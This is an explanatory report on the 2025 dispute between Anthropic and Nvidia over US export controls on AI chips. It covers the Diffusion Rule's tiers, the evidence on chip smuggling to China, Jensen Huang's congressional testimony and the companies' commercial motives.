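# Anthropic, Nvidia and the dispute over AI chip export controls

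## What did Anthropic ask for, and how did Nvidia answer?

In the spring of 2025, the American technology companies Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed publicly over export controls on AI chips. Export controls are government rules that ban sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, urged the US government to keep and tighten a new rule that limited sales of AI chips worldwide. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, wanted the rule changed and dismissed part of Anthropic's evidence as "tall tales".

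An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. A developer needs many thousands of them to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, and needs them again to run the finished model for customers. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute", and in 2025 they usually counted it in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia designs chips and sells them worldwide. Anthropic sells access to Claude, not chips, so a limit on foreign chip sales takes customers from Nvidia but not directly from Anthropic.

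### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The United States had barred exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but buyers could get around the ban by purchasing the chips in another country and shipping them on. The Diffusion Rule (the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion) was meant to close that route by covering nearly every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes in detail how the rule works.

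| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, among them the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | About 150 others, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027; more only through approved companies |
| 3 | About two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | None, in practice |

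The cap for a Tier 2 country was a total for the whole period, not a yearly quota. BIS defined it by processing performance, so it covered fewer chips of each new generation. A cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s allowed about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. Orders below the no-licence threshold of about 1,700 H100s did not count toward the cap, and the buyer only had to notify BIS. About thirty buyers, each ordering just under the threshold, could together import as many chips as the country's cap allowed.

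Bigger projects had to go through approved companies. An approved American firm could build data centres abroad if it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and three quarters in the United States and Tier 1 together, with no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. A company from a Tier 2 country could apply for approval for chips equivalent to up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, if it met strict security conditions and showed that it was cutting its supply ties with China. CSIS read the caps on friendly countries as an admission that Washington could not inspect every data centre. The caps would leave fewer spare chips in circulation, so fewer would reach China.

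### Anthropic's case

BIS was taking comments on the rule, and Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April. The next day, the company published a shorter version as a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).

Anthropic's whole case rests on its forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work through complex tasks alone for days or weeks. It held that the first nation to build such systems would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, delaying China by even a couple of years would be very valuable, and a policy could succeed without lasting long.

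According to what researchers call scaling laws, a model's performance depends predictably on its size, the amount of training data and the compute used in training. Anthropic said that training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, while chip performance had doubled every two years. Doubling at that rate for thirteen years gives a factor of only about 90, so most of the remaining growth must have come from spending on more chips and running them for longer. A country with worse chips can therefore make up part of the difference by using more of them, so export controls must limit the number of chips as well as their quality to have much effect.

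Anthropic then argued that the gap between the chips available to China and those available to America and its partners would widen every year without any new regulation, because the rule held China to a fixed performance threshold while other chips kept improving. By 2027, Anthropic wrote, countries with older chips could face training costs ten times as high.

If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, a buyer whose chips are *t* years behind pays 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much for the same training run. With *d* = 2, the buyer pays ten times as much when *t* is about 6.6 years. In 2027, that would be a rival whose chips stopped improving in 2020. A rival stuck at the 2022 level would pay between five and six times as much, and one stuck at the level of January 2025, when the rule came out, would pay only about twice as much.

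The year 2020 was an assumption in Anthropic's source. The figure comes from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a study for another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Scharre used a doubling time of 2.1 years and assumed that the restricted country had nothing better than Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that the United States had since barred from China. Over seven years, that rate gives a factor of ten. Scharre called the projection an upper bound that depended on a fixed threshold and "maximally effective" controls. Anthropic mentioned the fixed threshold in its filing but not the assumption of maximally effective controls, and the blog post mentions neither.

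This matters because the filing itself contains evidence that enforcement is imperfect. Anthropic described a smuggling trade in which some deals exceed $100 million. It also noted that China legally received about a million of Nvidia's H20s in 2024. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and Washington restricted it only in April 2025. In Anthropic's own table of chips, Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese chip from 2024, does two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as the A100. Since China was plainly not limited to 2020 technology, the real penalty in 2027 ought to be well below ten on hardware prices alone. But Scharre warned that the projection ignored the difficulty of making huge numbers of old chips work together, which would raise the true cost.

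Anthropic did not mention another of Scharre's findings. Training methods also improve, so the compute needed for a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. If those improvements stay public, a country without new chips still reaches each level two to three years after the leaders. That delay might be decisive if Anthropic's forecast is right, but in the longer term it is a modest gain from a worldwide licensing system.

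The R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, impressed the industry in January 2025 and persuaded some critics that the controls were failing. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named the embargo on high-end chips as the main constraint and said that Chinese companies "have to consume twice the computing power" for the same results, or up to four times as much once gaps in data efficiency are included. Anthropic's blog post rendered this as "2-4x more power", which most readers will take to mean electricity, though Liang was talking about computing power. The post also attributes the extra consumption to the chip restrictions, but Liang attributed at least the second doubling to less efficient use of data, which an embargo does not cause. The quotation does support the weaker claim that a laboratory that needs more compute for each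 result suffers more when chips are short.

Anthropic had better evidence in a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Epoch estimated that since late 2021, American laboratories had multiplied their training compute by five each year and Chinese laboratories by three. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of between four and five in three years. But a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), dates the American campaign against China's access to advanced computing from October 2022, about a year after Chinese growth slowed. Those controls cannot have started the slowdown, though they may well have prolonged it. A year after the dispute, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concluded that the controls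 do seem to limit the compute of Chinese companies but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model at a low price.

The filing's remaining argument for the rule was about where data centres are built. America's share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and lithium batteries. Anthropic feared the same for AI. Chips and electrical equipment are scarce, so a data centre built abroad probably means one fewer in America, and some foreign governments were offering very large subsidies. Anthropic warned that within three to five years the country could depend on foreign data centres for its own needs. This argument is more about industrial policy than security, since an American-run data centre in Poland would not obviously help a Chinese laboratory. The shift abroad was also not yet visible in the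 industry figures that CSIS used, in which planned capacity in North America through 2027 was roughly four times that of Europe and the Middle East, and four times that of Asia and the Pacific.

### What Anthropic wanted changed

Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule, and to leave it in force during any revision because Chinese firms would use a pause to stockpile chips. It also proposed three changes.

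One of the changes Anthropic asked for was to the tiers, and would have loosened the rule for some countries. A Tier 2 country with secure data centres and good control over its technology could move up or obtain more chips, for example by signing an agreement with Washington against smuggling. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign the agreement before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote Chinese use of their data centres, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

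Anthropic also wanted to lower the threshold below which orders needed no licence. An order of 1,700 H100s, just under the limit, costs about $40 million, and a smuggler could place several such orders. The company acknowledged that the threshold served legitimate trade. It did not propose a new number but suggested that the committee of government departments that already reviewed buyers work one out.

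Third, Anthropic asked for more money and better monitoring at BIS, arguing that controls achieve nothing without enforcement. As evidence, it cited shell companies in third countries, a Singapore prosecution over servers worth $390 million, smugglers who hid processors in a prosthetic baby bump, and others who packed chips alongside live lobsters.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia disputed Anthropic's claim that chips were being smuggled with lobsters. In a 1 May statement to the broadcaster CNBC, reproduced in McKay's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*, a spokesperson said American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" and stop telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled this way. The spokesperson also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and capable experts at every level of the technology, and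 that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

Nvidia argued that these particular methods of smuggling are implausible because AI hardware is too big and too delicate. Even if that is true, it rebuts only the two anecdotes. It doesn't address the shell companies or the Singapore servers, since smugglers can ship a crate of servers through a third country with misleading papers. Two weeks later, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a much broader claim. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he saw no sign at all of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers or countries. That claim needs separate evidence.

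Nvidia's broad claim is that American companies should win by making better products, not by seeking help from regulators. That claim could be right or wrong whether or not the smuggling stories are true. Even if they all are, controls that smugglers can evade may do more harm than good. Huang gave most of the reasoning for the claim in remarks that week. He told journalists in Washington on 30 April that China was "not behind", or only narrowly, and called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world" (Cove, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*). He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the chip industry was already losing China and that the rule, if it took effect unchanged, would force the industry to retreat from the rest of the world as well. He said demand would remain and Huawei would meet it.

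A narrow gap between China and its rivals could support either side. It could mean, as Huang argues, that controls have failed and now only cost sales, or, as Anthropic argues, that each remaining chip matters more. They disagree mainly about whether Huawei could replace Nvidia abroad, and how soon.

"National security is bigger than the interest of any single company," an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. The company stood by its filing and called shell companies and smuggling a well-documented problem, but it did not address the baby bumps.

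### Other objections to the rule

Microsoft had already made a better and fuller case against the rule than Nvidia did in its few sentences. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft accepted the rule's security standards for data centres but objected to its numerical caps. It argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India would turn to China if they could not be sure of buying enough American compute in a few years' time. Supporters of the rule could reply that China had little to sell. CSIS put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and cited a projection of 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million generally better ones in the United States alone. China would probably want to keep its own chips. This reply is strong for the rule's first years but weaker afterwards, because state money and necessity might narrow the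 gap, as CSIS acknowledged.

Microsoft and Anthropic agreed on more than the wider dispute suggests. Both wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources for enforcement, and countries with good security to be allowed more chips. But Microsoft wanted to abolish the caps, while Anthropic wanted to keep them and exempt fewer orders from them.

Oracle was much ruder. In *America Last?*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), called the rule an arbitrary allocation of markets that officials had passed off as an export control. Glueck's best point is about the limits on approved American companies, which could each place at most 25 percent of their compute in all Tier 2 countries together and 7 percent in any one of them. A company that placed 7 percent in each of its largest markets would reach the 25 percent limit after about three and a half countries. Glueck inferred that most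 of the world would receive nothing from such companies. This does not follow, because different companies could pick different countries or spread their compute more thinly, and every Tier 2 country also had its own cap of 50,000 chips.

Supporters usually replied that the limits hardly mattered, since more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the United States and Tier 1 countries combined. That was fair for the world as a whole, but CSIS pointed out that the limits did matter for Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026 and where Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion, probably more than the 7 percent limit allowed. Glueck also complained that nobody had consulted the industry. BIS allowed 120 days for comments, but only after it had issued the rule.

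*The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from a third think tank, Brookings, warned of a different problem. The rule would create an artificial chip shortage in about 150 countries and let a few approved companies ration the supply. Those companies would grow close to the officials in charge and press for interpretations that protected their position. This is regulatory capture, in which companies bend public rules towards their own interests. Meanwhile, the countries with the lowest priority for chips would build supply chains outside US control.

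Supporters could answer the charge of rationing by saying that Tier 2 companies might win approval too and that small buyers didn't need it. On foreign supply chains, they could reply that dependence was part of the plan. As CSIS described it, once a country's data and software sit with American providers, moving to Huawei costs too much. But this reply concedes half of the Brookings argument, that a few American firms would get a privileged position. It also holds only while staying with American providers is cheaper than leaving. CSIS thought that some countries might eventually build a modest alternative, and noted that the risk could look acceptable to someone who expected human-level AI within two or three years. The reply therefore depends on Anthropic's forecast, because nobody can build a rival chip industry by 2027 but several countries might over ten or fifteen years.

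### The withdrawal

The government dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its officers not to enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department promised a replacement.

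These are roughly Microsoft's reasons, and neither concerns whether smuggling was real. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion and warned about Huawei's Ascend chips and the use of American chips to train Chinese models. The government had given Nvidia what it wanted on the rule but still treated diversion as a problem. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that Morrison Foerster described.

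## How much of the smuggling claim was true?

Smugglers did send banned AI chips to China, probably hundreds of thousands of them by the end of 2025. Anthropic was right about that, but its filing offered weak evidence for it. Of the four cases in the filing, three had nothing to do with AI chips, and Anthropic misdescribed the fourth. Most of the good evidence appeared after the filing.

### The belly and the lobsters

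On 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai. She said she was five or six months pregnant, but an officer thought she looked further along, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China*. She was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones under a false belly. In *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, Liu judged from a photograph that the processors were Intel's Alder Lake chips, which run ordinary desktop computers and were popular with gamers. They are not AI chips, and the American controls on AI chips did not cover them. TechEBlog said the chips were smuggled to avoid import tax.

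Hong Kong Customs (2023) announced that on 28 April 2023 its officers had stopped a private car at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared the car empty, but they found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "computer display cards" in it, worth about HK$600,000 (US$76,500) in all. Club386's *Hong Kong customs seize 70 Nvidia graphics cards and lobsters* identified the cards as Nvidia's Quadro K2200. TechEBlog said that model dated from the mid-2010s and had 4 gigabytes of memory, and doubted that AI developers would want it. At Club386's price of about £300 each, the 70 cards together cost about as much as one H100.

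Both events happened, but neither involved a controlled AI chip. Anthropic had written that smugglers used these methods "to circumvent export controls", which is wrong for the prosthetic belly case and almost certainly wrong for the lobster case. It could easily have noticed the first error, because the article it cited for that case has "Intel Alder Lake CPUs" in its title. Within a week of the filing, Combs (2025) followed the footnotes in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* and found that neither haul came close to the hardware that AI requires.

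Nvidia's dismissal of the stories was no more careful, since customs officers had photographed the goods, as TechSpot pointed out. Its spokesperson was right only that nobody had found a large, heavy AI server under a fake belly, which Anthropic had not quite claimed.

The true stories are weak evidence for Anthropic's claim about AI chips, because one would expect to find similar cases even if the claim were false. People smuggle computer parts into China to avoid tax, and would do so even if nobody had ever smuggled an H100. Liu mentions a man with 160 Intel processors taped to his body and a fishing boat carrying 300 graphics cards. Customs officers caught the boat in 2021, a year before Washington first restricted AI chips. The belly and the lobsters belong to this older trade.

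### The filing's larger cases

Anthropic also described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost about $23,500 at the filing's prices, roughly a hundred times as much, so the smuggled chips cannot have been AI accelerators.

Anthropic's source for the case, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, says the chips convert analog signals to digital ones. According to the Korean customs account in The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, a dealer colluded with a maker of telecommunications equipment to order more chips than the maker needed. The dealer packed the surplus in small lots, passed it off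 as samples and flew it to China. The shipments totaled 96,000 chips, of which 53,000 needed an export permit because they had possible military uses.

This was at least a real breach of export controls. A legitimate buyer ordered more chips than it needed and someone sold the rest, a method that would also work for AI chips. But these were communications chips, so the case is not evidence for the conclusion Anthropic drew from its cases, that Chinese AI depends critically on American computing power.

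The fourth case is much more relevant. Anthropic wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the prosecutors had not alleged this. The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) reports that they told the court in March 2025 that three men had defrauded the server makers Dell and Super Micro by lying about where the servers would end up. The servers went to Malaysia. The link to DeepSeek came from the Singapore press, and the law minister, K Shanmugam, declined to speculate. Officials said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but did not say whether those chips were subject to export controls. It is also unclear whether there was a single scheme, since Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* divides the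 sum into about $250 million for two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, and $140 million for the third, Li Ming.

The case has grown since. In July 2026, Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, and a third allegedly deceived supplier, Asus. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Lim falsely named their own companies, the Aperia Group, as the final users of the servers. Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with proceeds of the alleged fraud. The police statement mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that prosecutors brought 41 charges over 917 servers against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November 2026.

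These charges have not been proven in court, but people who lie to suppliers about hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers usually want to hide where the servers are going. Anthropic would have done better to lead with this case and describe it accurately. Instead, it presented a guess in the press as an allegation by prosecutors.

### What American prosecutors found

Firmer evidence came from a US criminal case. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and their successor, the H200. Officials had seized about $50 million worth of chips by the time they announced the case in December 2025, according to The Washington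 Times (2025). Hsu's operation was therefore under way when Anthropic wrote its filing and Nvidia mocked it.

A much larger case concerns employees of Super Micro, the alleged victim in the Singapore case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises the indictment, in which prosecutors accuse the employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025 alone, again during the weeks of the dispute.

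### How many chips?

Criminal cases show only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Epoch AI tried to estimate the rest in H100 equivalents, a unit that counts one newer, faster chip as several. It made two estimates, one using evidence from outside China and the other using evidence from inside.

For the first, Epoch listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 of chips leaving the legal supply chain. The main ones are these:

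| Case | H100 equivalents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Aperia Group | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Three brokers (Leslie Zhou, Mike and William) | 9,200 | Press interviews |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |

The full list comes to about 282,000. Epoch reduced that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that a quarter of all diversion is detected, which would imply a total of 1.1 million if every allegation were true. Epoch's median estimate from this method is 530,000, so it discounts the allegations by about half.

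The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle without a broker. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch ran both calculations many times with random values for each unknown and averaged the results. The combined median is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China and three times what China got from legal H20 purchases.

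Nearly nine tenths of the documented total rests on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and no court has established either figure. Hao Global's guilty plea, the best evidence in the table, covers less than 1 percent. For the Singapore cases, Epoch seems to have converted the $390 million into H100s at $25,000 each, though officials had not said what the servers contained. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch based it partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch is open about most of these limitations, but its claim that the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 is a little strong, since the first estimate alone allows for a total of 180,000.

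Other published estimates provide only limited confirmation. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents in total. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure, and Epoch used the Center's model of the grey market, so an error in the Center's work could affect all three estimates.

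Anthropic's vaguest claim, that some deals exceed $100 million, is better supported than its named cases. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million deal to supply a Chinese appliance maker with 2,400 chips, according to press reports that Epoch quotes.

### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a higher number on 4 December 2026. It said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

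Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan, where most AI servers start out, records exports by the country it ships them to, while China records imports by the country that made them. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia is thus an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Importers may have little reason to hide smuggled servers from Chinese customs, because only American law forbids the trade and selling the chips inside China is legal.

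The mismatch alone proves little, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers, which are not restricted. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and use price to identify AI servers. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server. This is a good argument that many of the machines are AI servers, but it does not show that the shipments were illegal. Banned and licensed chips cannot be distinguished by price, and Washington had loosened its controls on paper by early 2026.

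Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. Anthropic's filing gives 1,200 watts for the GB200, a recent Nvidia chip. If all the power goes to GB200s, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.25 million chips. If the figure covers whole data centres, and cooling and other equipment add 50% to the chips' power use, the number falls to about 830,000. Older chips draw less power, so a mixed stock would be larger. Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 actual chips, not H100 equivalents, by the end of 2025, with an upper limit of 1.1 million. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is compatible with Epoch's estimate if smuggling continued at a high rate through 2026.

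The trade data account for only about a quarter of the claim, however. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect imports in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips to a server, that is about 220,000 chips, or some 0.4 gigawatts with cooling included. The rest must come from earlier years, from other routes (they believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source) or from the firm's private data. SemiAnalysis sells that data, and the article advertises two of its paid products by name, so the firm has a commercial interest in publishing a striking number. It also benefits from a reputation for accuracy, but outsiders cannot check this estimate, and it deserves less weight than Epoch's range.

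### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

By 1 December 2026, when two US House committees questioned him under oath, Huang was no longer defending his 2025 denial that chips were being diverted. The interview lasted nearly twelve hours and its transcript fills 253 pages, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

The two Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, published an index to the transcript in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). It says Huang refused to repeat his earlier denials and then admitted that "there is evidence of AI chip smuggling". This is the chairmen's wording, not Huang's, and they accused him in the same release of "willful blindness". Even by their account, he conceded only that there is evidence of smuggling, not that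 Nvidia smuggled chips or knew of it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says he also conceded that the country needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips.

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The suspicion comes from a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, including at least 136,000 AI chips. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounts for about 86,000. Some or all of the other 50,000 allegedly went to China.

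Investigators have found a gap between two counts, but they have not established where the chips went. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch's model therefore allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips reached China. Nvidia can also say in its defence that it checked, found most of the chips where they should have been, and later stopped selling to Megaspeed. But an inspection is a limited safeguard. William's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled.

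The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". These totals mean little, because the interview lasted twelve hours and guessing under oath can be dangerous. His ignorance of Megaspeed is harder to excuse, because few customers buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware and he had 27 days to prepare.

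Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where the questioning drew out much the same information, NPR reported. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statements. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised to seek facts about "who knew what and when they knew it". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows that it is false. Judging by Hsu's guilty plea, Huang's denial of May 2025 was false, but the plea concerns what Hsu knew, not what Huang knew. The published Megaspeed figures run to November 2025, so they cannot show what Nvidia knew six months earlier.

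## Was Anthropic acting responsibly or in its own interest?

Anthropic stood to profit from the rule it defended, and it probably also believed the rule would make the world safer. Either motive would have led to the same filing, so the filing alone cannot show which was stronger. Better evidence comes from cases where the motives conflict, such as a policy that lost Anthropic customers or an export control on its own products.

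### What each company stood to gain

Controls on China help Anthropic by weakening its competitors. A Chinese lab short of chips trains weaker models or serves fewer customers, so it takes less business from Claude in countries where both are available. The caps on friendly countries would have helped by freeing up chips for other buyers. Chip output is more or less fixed in the short run, so a chip that a Polish or Indian buyer could not have would most likely have gone to an American company.

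Anthropic came close to saying in its filing that it would benefit from the controls. It wrote that a shortage of chips was holding back American laboratories and that demand would probably exceed supply for years. It also praised the caps for keeping new data centres "in America and by American firms", which include Anthropic. But the rule would also have had a drawback for Anthropic, because it limited how much Amazon and Google, which supply much of its compute, could build abroad.

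Nvidia's interest is easier to quantify. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 shows $17.1 billion in sales to China, including Hong Kong, or 13 percent of revenue. According to Anthropic's filing, China received $12 billion worth of H20s in 2024, and Chinese firms had ordered another $16 billion worth before Washington restricted the chip. In May 2025, Nvidia told investors that the restriction would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

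Those losses came from the H20 restriction, not the Diffusion Rule. During the shortage, the rule would have cost Nvidia little, because it could have sold the chips to American buyers instead of buyers in capped countries such as Poland. The rule could have hurt Nvidia more later, once supply caught up and the capped countries had found other suppliers. Anthropic would have gained most from the caps during the shortage.

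Anthropic's stake has grown since then. Particle News reported in mid-2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion and that a funding round had valued it at about $965 billion. It went public in November. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, pointed out that the company now has a duty to its shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Olson also noted that Anthropic's shares fell on the news that Huang was returning to Nvidia after a brief absence, while other technology shares rose. Some investors evidently thought his return was bad for Anthropic, though Olson allowed that they might simply have been choosing chips over software.

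### What a motive does to an argument

Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. Whether smugglers send chips to China through Malaysia does not depend on what Anthropic gains by saying so, and outsiders can look at the trade figures. Motive matters when the audience has to take the speaker's word. That was partly true of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2027, because the company knew things about its unreleased models that nobody else did. For such claims, it is useful to ask how likely the company would be to say the same thing if it were false.

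An invented example shows how much a company's financial interest can affect the value of its support as evidence. Of 200 proposed controls, 100 are good and 100 are bad. A company that profits from controls supports 90 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones, so its support raises the chance that a control is good from 50 percent to only 60 percent. A company that loses money from controls supports 50 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, so its support raises the chance to 83 percent. The second company supports fewer controls, but its support is stronger evidence because it is five times as likely to support a good control as a bad one, while the first company is only one and a half times as likely.

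The same arithmetic applies to Nvidia, which sells the chips. If it would oppose 95 of the bad controls and 85 of the good ones, its opposition lowers the probability that a control is good from 50 percent to 47, which should change hardly anyone's mind about export controls.

Anthropic's claims also deserve somewhat less trust because the mistakes in its smuggling cases and the omission behind its tenfold cost figure all helped its argument. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was dishonest, since people check convenient facts less carefully than inconvenient ones, but it is a reason to check Anthropic's sources instead of relying on its summaries.

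### Did the position come before the interest?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported chip controls before the Diffusion Rule existed. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" strategy, in which democracies would build a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from their adversaries. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* mentions a January 2025 op-ed in which he made the case again with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Later that month, in an essay that 404 Media quoted at length, Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

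This consistency rules out the idea that Anthropic made up its position for the April filing. But Anthropic had been selling Claude since 2023, so Amodei already had a commercial interest when he wrote all three pieces. The October essay is the best evidence of conviction, because it came before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition an urgent problem for American laboratories. By February 2025 it was hard to separate security from commercial motives, because the same argument could serve both. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, that one Chinese company had now joined them, and that whether it could keep up depended on its chips.

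The policy is older than Anthropic's products. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a hostile column on the Chinese news site Ifeng, attributes five years of pressure on Nvidia to an "Anthropic faction". Yet by the column's own dates, on 1 March 2021 a US government commission recommended keeping China two generations behind in chips, and Anthropic announced its first big funding round on 28 May that year. The commission's chairman, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, was one of the investors. Some of Anthropic's backers seem to have wanted chip controls before they had an AI company to protect.

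Nvidia does no better on this test. Fortune (2025) quoted its January 2025 complaint that the Biden administration's rule "would do nothing to enhance US security". Nvidia's position was also consistent, but the company had been selling chips in China for years.

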